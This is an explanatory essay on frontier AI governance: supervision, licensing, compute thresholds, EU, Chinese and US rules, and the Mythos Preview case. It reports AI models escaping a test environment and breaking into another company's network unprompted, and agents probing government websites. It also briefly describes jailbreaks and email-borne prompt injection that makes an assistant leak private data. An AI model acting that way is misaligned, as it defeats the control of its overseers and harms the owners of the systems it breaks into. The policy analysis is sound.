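# Does AI Need Full Regulation or Lighter Oversight?

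## What oversight, regulation and supervision mean

Advanced AI models are computer programs that learn from very large bodies of data and can then write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks with little human help. A handful of companies, called frontier developers, build the most capable general-purpose models. Governments have begun to write laws for these models, including the European Union's AI Act. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but Congress has passed nothing comparable. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes the state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

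Most people in the debate agree that advanced AI needs some oversight, but they disagree about its form. Some want binding safety standards, inspections and a government power to refuse permission. Others think disclosure, audits, lawsuits and voluntary commitments would be enough, at lower cost. They also disagree about timing, particularly whether rules must be in place before AGI exists, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work.

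The debate in Washington usually contrasts "heavy-handed" regulation with a "light-touch" approach. After the November 2026 elections, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, described a Congress with an appetite for the former and an administration that prefers the latter. Neither adjective has a settled meaning, and people use "regulation" and "oversight" almost as loosely.

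### The main terms

Oversight, the broadest of the three terms, covers any arrangement that lets someone outside a company's product team learn what the company does and influence it. Government inspectors and outside auditors hired by the company both exercise oversight.

Regulation is a narrower term, meaning binding rules made under law, with a body that gathers information and can enforce them. Some scholars use the word for any sustained and deliberate attempt to steer other people's behaviour, including by a trade association or a standards committee. The legal sense suits the AI debate better because the debate is mostly about what the state should compel.

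A full regulatory regime combines binding safety standards, powers to inspect, and either penalties or the power to refuse permission. Lighter oversight has no licensing body, and its tools are voluntary commitments, disclosure duties, audits, liability, insurance and private certification.

Supervision comes from banking. The Federal Reserve explains in *About Bank Supervision* that regulation sets the rules for banks, while examiners check whether banks follow them. Examiners also judge how well a bank manages its risks, because no set of rules can cover every way a bank might fail. They can require the bank to fix the problems they find. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes the same method for AI and reduces it to two elements: officials' continuing access to information inside the company, and their discretion over when to act on it. A supervisor might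 offer informal advice about one model and delay the launch of the next. Supervision therefore needs fewer fixed rules than ordinary regulation, though a company may find it more intrusive.

### Three jobs

Any regulatory regime has to set standards, gather information and change behaviour. *Analysing Regulatory Space* (Scott, 2001) describes these tasks as setting norms, monitoring conduct and keeping it within limits. On a road, the speed limit is the standard, cameras gather the information and fines change how people drive. For AI, a standard might be that a developer must test each new model for dangerous abilities before release. Test reports and inspections would show the regulator whether the developer had done so, and a fine or a blocked release would give the developer a reason to comply.

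A government can do one of these jobs without the others. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required companies building the most advanced systems to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security, a federal agency, the results of their safety tests and how they protected their model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model). The rule would have set no safety standard and given the agency no power over a release. *Radical Optionality*, by the legal researchers Winter and Bullock (2026), defends this kind of rule, arguing that an agency that has handled such information for some years will write better standards if it ever needs to. The government dropped the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

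Disclosure duties also differ in who receives the information. A transparency duty requires a company to publish information, so that academics, campaigners and rival firms can check it. A reporting duty requires the company to give information to a government body in confidence, so it can include more detail without exposing trade secrets. According to Winter and Bullock, the California and New York laws consist mainly of transparency duties, while the code of practice under the EU AI Act asks for more detailed documents, some of which go to the European AI Office.

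### Before and after, hard and soft

Lawyers call controls *ex ante* if they apply before harm occurs, as safety standards and licences do, and *ex post* if they apply afterwards, as lawsuits and fines do. Officials who write ex ante rules have to guess which harms will occur. A court acting ex post can examine the facts of a real case, but it acts too late to protect the first victims, although the threat of a lawsuit may already have made the company more careful.

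Rules also differ in whether they are legally binding. Hard law is binding, while soft law consists of standards, guidelines and commitments that nobody can enforce in court as law. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026), a paper on AI-written contributions to open-source software, compares two well-known examples. The EU AI Act is binding, and among other things it requires that people be able to oversee certain AI systems and intervene in them. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is voluntary, yet the paper calls it the dominant working instrument of AI governance internationally.

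Voluntary measures can also become binding. The US Department of Defense makes compliance with a cybersecurity programme a condition of its contracts, and Winter and Bullock suggest doing the same with security standards for AI. They also point out that the state transparency laws essentially require the kind of safety document that frontier developers were already publishing by choice.

Hard and soft measures can each be ex ante or ex post. A licence is hard and ex ante, a negligence suit is hard and ex post, and a company's promise to test its models before release is soft and ex ante.

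### A test case: Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 the frontier developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the announcement, gives the model's hacking ability as the main reason. The model could find software flaws that the software's developers did not know about and then write code to exploit them, largely without human steering.

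Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

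Anthropic shared the model through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing it. It gave access for defensive work to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted defenders to be able to repair their systems before attackers had a comparable tool.

Good evidence from outside the company suggests that Mythos Preview is a danger to at least weakly defended systems, though some observers doubted that it was as dangerous as its developer said. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model solved 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises. No model had succeeded at that level before April 2025. The Institute also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a company network,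 which it estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it at all. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the Institute could not say whether the attack would have succeeded against a well-defended system. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in writing exploits.

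Anthropic's leaders held the model back at their own discretion, without an order from any government. Winter and Bullock observe that releasing a similarly capable model to the public without warning "would likely not have been illegal", although it might have caused significant harm. In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic stated that the decision did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments.

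The restriction was also temporary. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations and predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It later released a successor in two forms: Fable 5, which went on general release with safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos 5, which lacked the relevant safeguards and was kept for a small group of trusted partners. By October, Anthropic was offering qualifying security professionals three tiers of access to its advanced cyber capabilities.

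### Why outsiders want a say

The first argument for oversight is that a developer collects the revenue from a model, while much of the possible damage falls on people who never dealt with the developer. Economists call such harm an externality. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners that joined Glasswing in June, a major attack on the partner's software could affect more than 100 million people. If someone used a freely available model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients would bear most of the loss. A company that considers only its own profits and losses will accept more of this risk than the public would.

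Anthropic held its model back anyway, so the incentive does not always determine what a company does. Companies care about their reputations, and some of the people who run them care about the harm itself. But the public would need every frontier developer to show the same restraint, including those with the most to gain from a quick release.

Benefits spill over too, as opponents of heavy regulation rightly insist. A model that finds flaws can protect people who never pay for it. Winter and Bullock, who favour some oversight, cite nuclear power as a warning. Strict rules arguably kept cheap, clean electricity off the market, and they think hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution as a result. A regulator that blocks a useful model harms outsiders, just as a reckless developer does. The externality is a reason for someone to weigh the public's interest,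 but it doesn't settle which policy instrument would serve that interest best.

The second argument is that developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its own staff on 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model before the announcement, but they could do so because Anthropic gave them access. Outsiders without that access could hardly have objected to a risk they had no means of knowing about.

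Winter and Bullock note that an AI system may have capabilities that even its creators are unaware of at first, and a company often learns what a model can do only by testing it after training. A regulator with access to the company's files could therefore learn only what the company already knows. Learning more requires more and better tests, and governments struggle to hire people who can run them, since private pay in the field can exceed public salaries by orders of magnitude. This lack of knowledge is a reason to let outsiders examine AI systems, and also to distrust detailed rules written by officials who have not yet done so.

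### What "light" and "heavy" measure

The term "light touch" can evidently cover a good deal of government involvement. The American Action Forum, in *Regulatory Approaches to AI*, defines it as minimal government restrictions that let innovation thrive. The same think tank also recommends a "light-touch, risk-based framework" with stronger safeguards wherever the potential for harm is high. The Foundation for American Innovation's *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026) discusses the Mythos case and, as its title shows, argues for more than leaving companies alone.

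The choice between full regulation and lighter oversight is confusing partly because it combines four separate questions: how many rules there are, how much outsiders can inspect, who can stop a release, and how many companies are covered. The answers can vary independently, as three arrangements already described show.

| | Proposed federal reporting rule | Supervision as Wills proposes it | Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview |
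|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | One main duty, to report | Few fixed rules | No legal rule decided the matter |
| How far outsiders can look in | Test results and security measures, in confidence | Internal documents, meetings and staff | As far as Anthropic allowed its chosen testers and partners |
| Who can stop a release | The company | The company or government supervisors | Anthropic |
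| Companies covered | About five | Developers above a set level of computing power | One |

The reporting rule is light by nearly every measure. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Supervision is light if measured by the number of rules, but not for a frontier developer that has to wait for permission to launch. The law Wills has in mind could be short, and it would leave most of the industry alone. But it would forbid developers to train a model above the threshold unless they submitted to supervision, and the supervisors could then delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

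It is hard for lawmakers to control how many companies a law covers, because a cutoff can become outdated as the technology changes. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million, and Winter and Bullock conclude that the bill's cutoff would already have been largely obsolete. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that the law cover large AI developers instead of particular models or their uses. This would exempt a small firm even if it built a powerful model cheaply, which may be a strength or a weakness depending on where one expects the danger to come from.

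In the Mythos case, Anthropic's own decision to wait protected the public for a time, but it did not bind anyone else. Oversight would have improved on that if it had given someone outside Anthropic's invited testers earlier knowledge of the model, or given someone other than Anthropic the power to stop a release. It would also have to work on a developer less willing to wait.

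## Licensing and approval before release

A licensing law bars a company from releasing a product until a government regulator approves it, which is how most countries treat new medicines. Most other laws let a company sell a product until somebody shows that it has broken a rule. No country yet requires this approval for frontier AI models in general, and proposals to require it differ in detail.

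1. Before a large training run, the developer registers it with the regulator. It states how much computing power it will use, what it expects the model to be able to do and how it will protect the weights. A strict law would also require permission to start.
2. During and after training, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and checks whether its safeguards hold. Outside experts run tests of their own.
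3. The developer applies to release the model and hands over the results. The regulator compares them with the safety standards, then approves the release, attaches conditions, limits access to certain customers or refuses.
4. After release, the developer reports accidents and new findings. It repeats the risk assessment if the model turns out to be able to do more than the tests suggested.
5. If the developer breaks the conditions, or the model proves too dangerous, the regulator suspends or withdraws the licence.

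Withdrawing a licence works only for some models. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers. But once the developer has published the weights, anyone may have a copy, and withdrawing the licence won't remove those copies. A regulator would need to be much surer that a model is safe before approving the release of its weights.

### The case for government approval

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued for a regime of this kind. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They wanted rules for general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Such rules would apply before anyone knew whether a particular model was dangerous.

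One premise of the case for licensing is that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian, have seemed to arrive suddenly. Researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are. Even if abilities emerge gradually, developers can miss them because a general-purpose model can attempt far more tasks than anyone could test. A model can also gain abilities after release, when users train it further on specialised data, connect it to other software or find better ways to prompt it. For example, users discovered that asking models to reason step by step improved their answers considerably.

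Another argument for requiring approval before release is that a developer can't reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in use. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get round the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email, so that an AI assistant reading the inbox sends the owner's private data to the attacker. Even a perfectly obedient model could be misused, because the same ability can serve good and bad ends. A company and a propagandist may ask for much the same piece of persuasive writing, and the model often can't tell which of them is asking.

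The remaining premise is that abilities spread. Training a leading model is expensive, but running a finished one costs far less, so many more people can misuse one than can build one. Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. Stanford researchers then used LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT for less than $600. Anderljung and colleagues concede that their examples may not be typical and that some of the copying was harmless or useful. They also call open release an important public good in many cases, but they would hold back the most dangerous models until developers can show that release is safe.

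Together these premises make a good case for checking models before release. If a developer unknowingly releases a model with a dangerous ability, and others copy the model before anyone notices, a later fine or lawsuit can't undo the release. But the premises don't show that a government must do the checking, because a company could meet the same need by testing its models thoroughly and holding back the dangerous ones. The argument for a licence also depends on companies not doing this reliably on their own, and on a regulator judging the results well enough to improve matters.

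Anderljung and colleagues propose three building blocks for regulation. The first is safety standards, written by experts from industry, government and elsewhere, which could later become law. The second is registration, reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers, which would let the regulator see what developers were doing. The third would make developers comply, either through an authority that can punish violations or through licences for releasing models and possibly for developing them.

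The paper calls self-regulation an important first step but probably not a sufficient one. It argues that companies pursuing innovation can harm others, and that a voluntary certificate gives nobody the power to penalise a company that ignores the standard. The paper offers little evidence for this, and the events of 2026 provide better evidence on both sides. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that staff had warned OpenAI's leaders about poor supervision of model tests, and that the leaders had dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. Yet in the same month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and decided not to release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, though only after its agents had broken into or probed outside systems, including government websites.

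In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits. The coalition welcomed the companies' promises of transparency but complained that they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Opponents of a central regulator usually dispute the assumption that officials would judge well.

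### Does the proposal ask too little?

The 2023 proposal is too weak for people who want much tighter control. It offers licences as one option among several and leaves open which models the rules would cover. Its initial standards deal mainly with the decision to release a model. More demanding standards, such as assessing risks before training and avoiding large jumps in ability between models, appear only as examples of what might come later. Four months before the paper came out, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

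The best argument against relying on a check before release is that it may come too late. Even Anderljung and colleagues, in their account of how abilities spread, note that thieves can steal a model before its developer releases it. Developers' staff also use new models internally, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network without being instructed to. A licence required only for public release would not have covered those models.

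Licensing the training run would close this gap, but the regulator would have no model to test and would have to rely on a forecast of the model's abilities. That forecast will be poor if dangerous abilities appear unexpectedly. The regulator could still examine the developer's security, testing plans and record, but these are facts about the company rather than the model, which is one reason to ask whether the law should cover models at all.

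### Uses, models or companies

A law can regulate particular uses of AI, particular models or the companies that build those models. This choice determines who needs a licence.

Rules on uses might cover AI in hiring, policing or power stations. They let a regulator concentrate on places where mistakes do serious damage. But they offer little protection against criminals, who will not apply for permission, or against AI abilities that nobody has foreseen. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such rules can be more burdensome than rules on developers, because every business that uses AI has to comply and some will decide not to use it.

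Regulators need a way to identify powerful models, and they usually use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. They can estimate it before a model exists, and for years it was a fair guide to ability. California's SB 1047 set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Developers above the threshold would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", which included mass casualties and damage of more than $500 million. The state's attorney general could have sought damages from a developer whose failure to comply caused such harm.

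No research had shown that models become dangerous at 10²⁶ operations. Supporters of the bill mostly defended the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Critics replied that computing power gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold would eventually cover ordinary models. The legislature therefore added the $100 million cost condition.

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed number of operations covers more and more developers. The second condition, a fixed sum of money, solved that problem but worsened another, because it covers fewer and fewer of the models that matter. DeepSeek's final training run, for example, cost under $6 million. That figure understates what the company spent on the model because it leaves out earlier research and experiments, but SB 1047 would also have counted only the computing used in training.

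DeepSeek's model fell below the compute line too. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as

6 × (parameters active at each step) × (pieces of text in the training data).

DeepSeek reported training a model with 37 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers it uses to process each piece of text) on 14.8 trillion pieces of text. At the standard estimate of six operations per active parameter for each piece of text, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of SB 1047's threshold.

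Training compute has also become a worse guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem before answering and does better with more time. The computing power it uses while answering is not part of training. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that a smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047, although it could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and programming.

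Even counting the operations is difficult. Developers often train one model on text written by another, and a regulator would have to decide whether to count the computing used to produce that text. Training runs also fail and restart, so the regulator would also have to decide whether to count the repeated part twice. Companies near the threshold would have good reason to choose the lower figure, and officials would have to spend time checking.

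A regulator could update the threshold as the technology changes, if the law allows it. A law could also avoid technical measures and define the models it covers by the danger they pose. But officials may not know whether a model is dangerous until they have tested it, and they can't test it unless the law already covers it.

The company-based law that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose might apply to firms that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing power. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. The spending threshold would stay useful when training methods changed, because frontier companies would probably still spend heavily. The law could also cover risks that aren't tied to any one model, such as the theft of research secrets or an employee sabotaging safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be,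 so a legislature could use the same threshold for either a disclosure rule or a licence.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have championed a bill in Congress, *The Frontier Act* (2026), that provides for licensed outside organisations to assess "very large" frontier developers. Its definition of AI development spending includes training, modification, security and evaluation.

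Rules that cover only large companies could miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues found that other developers commonly matched or improved on new results within one or two years. Such rules would therefore probably catch a dangerous ability when it first appeared, since the first model to have it is usually expensive, but would miss many later copies. Covering only large companies is reasonable if the main purpose is to give the public early warning, but a poor choice if the main fear is of criminals using cheap copies. A licence for American developers wouldn't stop a foreign company from publishing such a copy either. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules on models and uses should keep some role.

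### The European Union

The EU AI Act regulates both uses of AI and AI models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 1047. By the rule of thumb above, DeepSeek's model would have fallen below this threshold too. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold without new legislation.

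A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets the test or will do so. It then has four main duties under Article 55:

- to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- to assess and reduce systemic risks;
- to report serious incidents to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models;
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

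The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act either way. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter write a framework that sets out which risks they will accept, and they send the AI Office a report on each new model around its launch. They must consider four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Most leading American developers signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

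The EU does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Under the Code, the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Commission's strongest powers apply after release. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that expected a recall would have a good reason to delay its launch.

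These powers are also recent. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. The proposal kept the duties on the most powerful models.

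### China

China comes closer to requiring approval. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing for any public service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret this to include most general chatbots. The company applies to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Local officials examine the documents and test the service before sending the application to the national office. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services.

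Filing is in practice a form of approval, because a company can't lawfully launch a covered service until officials accept its application, and they can send it back for changes. A 2024 technical standard requires the company to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should decline to answer, and the model must decline at least 95% of those the testers choose. A second bank contains questions that the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of these. The second test discourages companies from passing the first by making a model that refuses nearly everything.

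Much of the standard deals with political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing. The Measures also require that generated content uphold "core socialist values". A model could pass these tests and still be very good at breaking into computers. The Measures exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover the internal use that worries the strictest Western critics. China's experience shows that a government can examine hundreds of AI services before launch without halting the industry. It is weaker evidence that officials can recognise a catastrophic risk, because they have mostly been checking for other things.

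### Proposals in Congress

The United States has no general law requiring a federal agency to review a frontier model before release, and the state laws mostly require disclosure. Members of both parties have proposed such a review. An early bipartisan bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, an announcement from Senator Maggie Hassan's office. Three more recent Senate bills set out what a developer would have to do before launch.

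Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, put forward the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* in July 2026. That September, he tried to pass a different bill, which Belmore (2026) calls the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026* in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

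| | Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | Warner, July 2026 | Warner, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Models that are, or could be modified to be, very good at tasks posing a serious risk to the country | Frontier AI developers |
| Reviewing body | Department of Energy | National Security Agency | New AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
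| Duty before release | Take part in testing; hand over code, data and weights on request | Give access, including weights, at least 21 days ahead | Give access at least 45 days ahead; put a safety plan in place |
| Standard to meet | None | None; security guidance is voluntary | Technical standards set by the board |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require developers to take part in a testing programme before deploying a model, but it is not a licensing law. A violation would cost at least $1 million a day. A developer that cooperates may release the model even if the Energy Department's report on it is alarming. The department could perhaps delay a launch by testing slowly, because the bill sets no deadline for finishing the tests. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the bill would keep a model off the market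 until the model met the bill's safety criteria, but the text contains no such criteria.

The bill's main purpose is to gather evidence. Within 360 days of its passage, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards and licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Compute thresholds go out of date quickly, and the secretary could propose a new one during that time, but adopting it would require an act of Congress, which is a slow process.

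Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote to congressional leaders, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against stifling American innovation, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

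Warner's July bill has a smaller minimum fine, $100,000 a day, and its testing provisions also give the reviewing agency no power to refuse a release. His September bill went further by letting its board set enforceable standards. On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing patchwork of state laws, and warned against legislating in haste.

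Cruz objected to this bill but not to all federal rules. He told the Senate he was working on a bill about catastrophic risk with the Republican leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Earlier that month, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) had described negotiations over a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. Of the recent Senate proposals, this one came closest to giving the government a true power to refuse approval. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*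 (2026).

The federal government has already stopped a model without a licensing law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The department lifted the order on 30 June after private negotiations. This account comes from *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), a letter from five Democratic senators. The government had cited an undisclosed security concern, which it later described as a narrow jailbreak.

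The senators accepted that the concern may have been genuine, but objected that nobody outside the government knew what standard the models had failed. They asked how a company could challenge such an order, and feared that customers who couldn't rely on American models would turn to Chinese ones. A licensing law could answer some of these complaints by setting published standards, deadlines and a right of appeal. It would also make refusal a routine possibility for every covered model, whereas the June order was an exception.

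## The argument for oversight without heavy regulation

Senator Cruz's complaints about Warner's bill, that it was hasty and gave officials too much authority, belong to a broader case against putting a central regulator in charge of AI. Most people who make that case accept that AI needs some oversight. Their argument has five premises:

1. AI creates risks that call for some oversight.
2. A central regulator would not know enough to write good rules.
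3. Companies or other interest groups would capture the regulator, or use it as a chokepoint to hold back products that threaten them.
4. The regulator's rules would be hard to undo if they turned out to be wrong.
5. Lighter instruments, such as disclosure, audits and liability, would secure most of the benefit.

If all five premises are true, a government should use the lighter instruments instead of a central regulator. The argument needs the last premise because ignorance, capture and rigidity show only that a regulator would make mistakes, and a country without one will make mistakes too. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) accuses lawmakers of the "nirvana fallacy", the economist Harold Demsetz's term for comparing a flawed arrangement with an ideal one instead of a realistic alternative. The warning also applies to anyone who compares a flawed regulator with perfect courts,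 auditors or companies.

### Existing law, resilience or a new framework

Opponents of heavy regulation disagree about what should take its place, and an objection to one of their positions may leave the others untouched.

Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues that the existing general law of negligence, fraud, contract and consumer protection can deal with most harm from AI. Courts have handled cases about opaque machines before. When drivers sued Toyota over cars that accelerated unexpectedly, a federal court let the litigation continue even though a plaintiff's expert could not identify the software bug responsible. Dickinson also endorses what the libertarian writer Adam Thierer calls permissionless innovation, the principle that people may build and release new technology without asking anyone. The law intervenes once the technology has demonstrably caused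 harm, so the burden of proof falls on its critics rather than its developer.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that attempts to keep powerful models out of the wrong hands will fail, and that society should make itself more resilient. For example, a convincing scam email written with AI still has to get past the recipient's spam filter. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, reaches a similar conclusion from international politics. Anyone can copy a model's weights in seconds, researchers publish the main training methods, and a training run in a rented data centre looks much like a weather forecast from outside. Since no government can stop every other country from building capable models, he would spend public money on protecting critical infrastructure and detecting hostile AI systems.

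Resilience depends on someone giving defenders time, though. The companies in Project Glasswing could repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool because Anthropic held Mythos Preview back. Resilience is harder to achieve in biology, because nobody can patch the human body as quickly as a web browser. Koonin warns that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make dangerous pathogens, and that it may help people design DNA sequences that existing screening would miss. Besides building resilience, he would require frontier developers in the United States to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents, and to open those records to a government body. He also sees merit in letting that body demand fixes before a problem becomes a crisis, which would make his proposal fairly intrusive for the companies it covered.

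A third group wants a new but light framework. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, supports enforcing existing law against people who misuse AI but thinks it leaves a gap. In his example, criminals use an AI agent to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. The police would have to pursue each one, while the developer, who could perhaps have prevented them all, might have little or no duty to do so. This is a serious problem for the view that existing law is enough, at least if courts prove reluctant to hold developers responsible for their customers' crimes. Ball would fill the gap with government-licensed private regulators.

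### Another moral panic?

Dickinson doubts that AI is different enough from earlier inventions to need its own laws. He describes a cycle in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate. In 1899 a writer in the *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* warned that magazines were spreading "brain-rot". In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and a Senate subcommittee held hearings. Publishers then adopted a strict content code to keep the government from imposing one.

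This history is a good reason to ask for evidence before legislating. But most of these fears were about how readers would think or behave, and the critics had little solid evidence of harm. The evidence about frontier AI comes from what the models have done. Britain's AI Security Institute watched Mythos Preview complete a simulated attack on a company network, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into a real company's network. People can still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, but the claim that AI calls for some oversight is the least likely of the five premises to be wrong.

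### What a regulator can know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that nobody can gather all the knowledge needed to run an economy, because it is scattered among millions of people. Dickinson applies this "knowledge problem" to technology. To write the best rules for self-driving cars, officials would need to understand sensors and software. They would also need to know how much risk people in each town will accept, how they weigh safety against convenience, and what the local roads and weather are like. Much of this knowledge isn't in any database. People often discover their own preferences only when they have to choose, as Dickinson did when he bought a house and had to decide how much fire insurance he wanted. Better data and better AI would therefore not solve the regulator's problem.

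His other example is alcohol. Researchers still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful, after at least a century of interest in the question. A draft federal report in January 2025 found that even one drink a day raises the risk of liver cirrhosis and several cancers. Later that year, a review for the National Academies associated moderate drinking with more breast cancer but fewer deaths overall. He asks how legislators could write wise rules for generative AI if experts can't settle this question. A law against political deepfakes may stop some deception, but it may also discourage parody that would have persuaded people. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so a legislature that passed such a law would be making people comply with a guess.

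The knowledge problem is most serious for rules that affect many different businesses and people, such as rules on how employers or banks may use AI. It matters much less for a rule against releasing a model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. To apply that rule, officials need to know what the model can do, not how people in each town feel about convenience. Knowledge of the model's abilities is concentrated in a few companies, and testing can improve it.

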